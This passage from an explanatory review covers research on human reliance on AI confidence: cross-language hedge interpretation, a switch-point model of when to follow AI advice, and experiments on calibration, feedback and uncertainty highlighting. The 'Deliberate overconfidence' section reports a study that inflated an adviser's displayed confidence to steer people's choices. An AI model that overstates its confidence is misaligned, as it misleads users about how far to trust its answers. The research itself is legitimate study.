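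It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so Italian and Japanese speakers weren't rating translations of the same sentences, and the Italian hedges may have been stronger. With seven to ten people per language, a few unusual raters could also shift the averages.

The study can't show how widely people agree on the order of hedges either, because the researchers excluded anyone who clearly departed from the expected order on their attention checks by giving a strong hedge a minimum below 40% or a weak one a maximum above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, two of the Chinese speakers and one of the Japanese speakers. If some of them were reading carefully but interpreted the hedges differently, the remaining ratings understate the disagreement in those languages.

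In most of the English splits, one person differed from everyone else. At least two people were in the smaller group for three sentences, including "I guess d." and "There's a chance this is correct." Japanese had eight such sentences. One means "I can't assert it, but it may be A", which hedges twice. People seemed to disagree over whether two hedges together mean almost no confidence or only moderate doubt.

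## Whether people decide better with a well-ranked signal

People who see an AI's answer and some sign of its confidence still have to decide whether to follow the answer. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones will be critical to this choice, because people tend to trust a confident AI more even when it is wrong. But a good ranking can help only if people know how to act on it.

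### When to follow the AI

In 2025, Li and Steyvers built a mathematical model of how people choose between their own answer and an AI's. In the model, a person starts with their own answer, then sees the AI's answer with a confidence score. The person follows the AI if the score is above a certain level, called the switch point, and otherwise keeps their own answer. The best switch point is the score at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right.

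In the simplest version, the person is right with the same probability, c_h, on every question, and the AI is right with probability θ_m. On a log-odds scale, the AI's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for its right answers and one for its wrong answers. The distance between their centres, divided by their standard deviation, is d. AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The share of final answers that are right is then

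$$P(\text{right})=c_h\bigl[\theta_m\Phi(r)+(1-\theta_m)\Phi(r+d)\bigr]+\theta_m\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

where

$$r=\frac{\text{logit}(c_h)-\text{logit}(\theta_m)}{d}-\frac d2$$

and logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong ones. The first part of the formula counts the questions on which the person keeps their own answer and is right. The second part counts those on which they follow the AI and it is right.

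Suppose the person is right 55% of the time, the AI is right 66% of the time, and its AUROC is 0.76.

1. An AUROC of 0.76 gives d = 1.00.
2. The log-odds of 0.55 and 0.66 are 0.20 and 0.66, so r = (0.20 − 0.66)/1.00 − 0.50 = −0.96.
3. Φ(r) is 0.17 and Φ(r + d) is 0.51. The person passes over 17% of the AI's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones.
4. The result is 0.55 × (0.66 × 0.17 + 0.34 × 0.51) + 0.66 × 0.83 = 0.71.

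Together they do better than either would alone. The formula doesn't include the AI's overall level of confidence, because adding a constant to all its log-odds shifts both curves by the same amount and leaves d unchanged.

The best switch point does, however, depend on how confident the AI typically is. A modest AI might have a typical confidence of 62% when it is right and 38% when it is wrong, and a bold one 92% and 82%. Both have d = 1. The person in the example should follow the modest AI above 39% and the bold one above 82%, and will reach 0.71 with either. Using the 39% switch point on the bold AI means following it almost every time, which gives 0.66, no better than the AI alone. Using the 82% switch point on the modest AI means ignoring most of its right answers, which gives 0.59.

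The result therefore depends on the reader already knowing how the AI's confidence maps to its accuracy, which leaves the calibration to the reader instead of the engineer. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that real people aren't ideal observers and describe their predictions as an upper bound.

### The dot-counting experiment

To test the model, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours had the most. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then revise both. Each of the 100 trials ended with the right answer. The researchers divided people among five AIs. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each group, using the group's accuracy before advice.

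| AI accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With AI accuracy fixed at 0.66, people's final accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.78 as AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.99. They came within four points of the formula in every group. (They can slightly exceed it because they know that they saw some animations better than others, which this version of the model leaves out.)

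The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, yet it helped people reach an accuracy of 0.78, higher than with three of the four more accurate AIs. With a perfect ranking, people could have accepted all its right answers and answered the other 45% themselves with an accuracy of 0.57, which gives 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 0.81. Such reversals may be uncommon among real models. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC across 102 variants of language models, so the more accurate model usually ranked its answers better.

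Most of the benefit also came at AUROCs that chatbots seldom reach. Final accuracy was only two points higher at an AUROC of 0.76 than at 0.50, a difference that could be chance with 21 to 23 people per group. On recent benchmarks, stated confidence mostly had an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.85.

Chatbot users are in a harder position in other ways. They seldom find out which answers were right, so they can't learn how confidence relates to accuracy, as people did here. The confidence they see is usually expressed in words, whose meaning varies with the reader and the topic. Many also ask because they have no answer of their own.

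Questions that a chatbot is unsure about are also likely to be hard for the user. Every dot animation had the same numbers of dots, so people should have been about as accurate when the AI was unsure as on the other trials. But in the study of model explanations by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected GPT-3.5's answer were right only 33% of the time. If the person in the worked example were right that rarely on the questions where the AI was unsure, the same switch point would give an accuracy of 0.64, worse than always following the AI.

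### Learning an adviser's scale

People can correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right from its confidence alone. The study presented this as another dot-counting task, but the colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and people learned immediately after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

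| AI's confidence | Best rule for accepting its answer | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low much more easily than for scores that ranked answers in the wrong order. By the end, they were as good at judging the overconfident and underconfident AIs as the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's errors at first and 19% at the end. The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong, and 44% of the people who worked with it never learned to use its scores, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

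The signal was unusually clean, though. The curves for right and wrong answers were so far apart that AUROC was above 0.99, and an ideal judge could have been correct 97% of the time. With a noisier signal, people would learn less from each piece of feedback about where to put the switch point. Li and Steyvers also expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, each with 126 participants. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, but it was right 70% of the time in each case. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback. After ten practice photos, they said whether the AI seemed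 underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, then did 30 more photos. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round which kind of AI they had, and gave them feedback on the ten practice photos.

| | AI's average confidence: 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the mismatch: no help | 29% | – | 26% |
| Noticed the mismatch: told, with feedback | 76% | – | 74% |
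| Rate of adopting the AI's advice: no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice: told, with feedback | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy: no help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy: told, with feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people took the AI's confidence at face value, and they gained less from a miscalibrated AI than from a calibrated one. Telling people about the miscalibration didn't fix this. Those who knew their AI was overconfident took its advice less often than people with a calibrated AI, although both AIs were equally accurate. They seem to have discounted the answers along with the confidence.

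Nobody could have learned much from ten photos. If an AI is right 70% of the time, its accuracy over ten answers varies by about 14 points from chance alone, so even someone who kept perfect records couldn't reliably detect a 10-point gap. That would take more than 80 answers marked right or wrong. Few chatbot users will ever check that many on one topic, and a model update may change how confidence maps to accuracy before they finish.

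### Deliberate overconfidence

An overconfident adviser can also improve people's decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had people date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes from census data. Each question had two options. People answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could move the slider. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on single questions. (The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.)

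The researchers used data from these sessions to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve their final answers. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, the new confidence in the recommended answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged, and a larger β raises the minimum confidence shown. With β at 1, no advice appears with less than 73% confidence. The function changes the level of confidence but keeps the order, because it is strictly increasing.

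In a new experiment with 50 people per task, the inflated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then repeated two of the tasks in the UK, where final accuracy was higher with inflated advice than with the original advice, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

Inflating the advice's confidence probably worked because people followed good advice too rarely. In the first round, they dated 64% of the paintings correctly on their own and 76% after seeing advice that was right about 90% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. In the study by Li and colleagues, the AI's advice on city photos was right 70% of the time and people were right 65% of the time without help, so they had much less to gain from following it more often. This may be why overconfidence helped in one study and hurt in the other.

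Both studies suggest that the level of confidence matters to human readers. Level drops out of the formula only because the ideal person it describes adjusts the switch point, and people without feedback mostly don't. Vodrahalli and colleagues nevertheless warn that inflated confidence can mislead users and say their method isn't ready for practical use. They also didn't test what happens when people work with such an adviser long enough to adapt to it.

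### People's own confidence

The best switch point also depends on how often the person is right, which people may misjudge. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested whether helping people match their confidence to their accuracy would improve how they used an AI. It reports that this help made some aspects of their reliance more appropriate but didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. Participants' final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, but they had averaged 78% before seeing its advice, so the advice can't explain much of their accuracy.

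An AI's level of confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions.

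Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. The reliability term of their Brier score, which measures calibration error, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. Their discrimination didn't improve credibly more than that of the other groups, so they had learned a better overall level of confidence but little about which cells were hard to judge.

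### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

Designers can save people some of this work by showing them which parts of an answer to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of cars by their cargo space and length. For some people, the tool coloured numbers red if their token probability was 50% or less. On a question where the first reply usually contained an error, 26% of people chose correctly without colours and 53% with red marks. When the tool also marked more probable numbers in green, 58% chose correctly.

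The colours worked by making people check. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see them. However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query on that question, so a second query was likely to return the right figures.

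Poorly placed marks don't help. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports a study in which 30 programmers corrected short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes per program. Marks on low-probability tokens fell on correct words such as "class" and "return" and missed obvious errors. Programmers took 9.6 minutes on average with these marks and 9.3 with none.

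When the marks instead showed code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed, the average was 8.6 minutes. With these marks, the programs passed 50% of the tests, compared with 38% without marks and 30% with the token-probability marks, though these differences weren't statistically significant. A real tool would have to predict such edits in code that nobody had corrected yet, so its marks would probably be less accurate.

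Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three places to show uncertainty in a chatbot's answer. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw individual words shaded by token probability, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw one score for the whole answer. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

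| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

Marking single words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people trusted it more without getting better at telling when to trust it. None of the displays reliably changed accuracy.

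Marking the reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because the paper separately gives rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%. People in this group were also less confident in their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

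The experiment can't show that the placement of the marks caused these differences, because the displays also differed in their design and source of confidence. The researchers didn't select responses for the quality of their uncertainty scores or calibrate those scores, and they note that such scores are often too confident. If the marks didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, no display could have made people more accurate. Checking was also harder than in the car study, where one more query could be enough to verify an answer. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

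Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can also make the rest look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The risk is greatest when a model repeats an error in every sample, because comparing samples for agreement misses it.

A tool can instead turn the marks into a list of things to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that groups the doubtful parts of a long answer and ranks them by priority. In a test, 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking verified answers more efficiently and used their effort better with this tool than with ordinary confidence cues. The tool also explained each doubt and suggested what to do about it, so the ranking may explain only part of the improvement.
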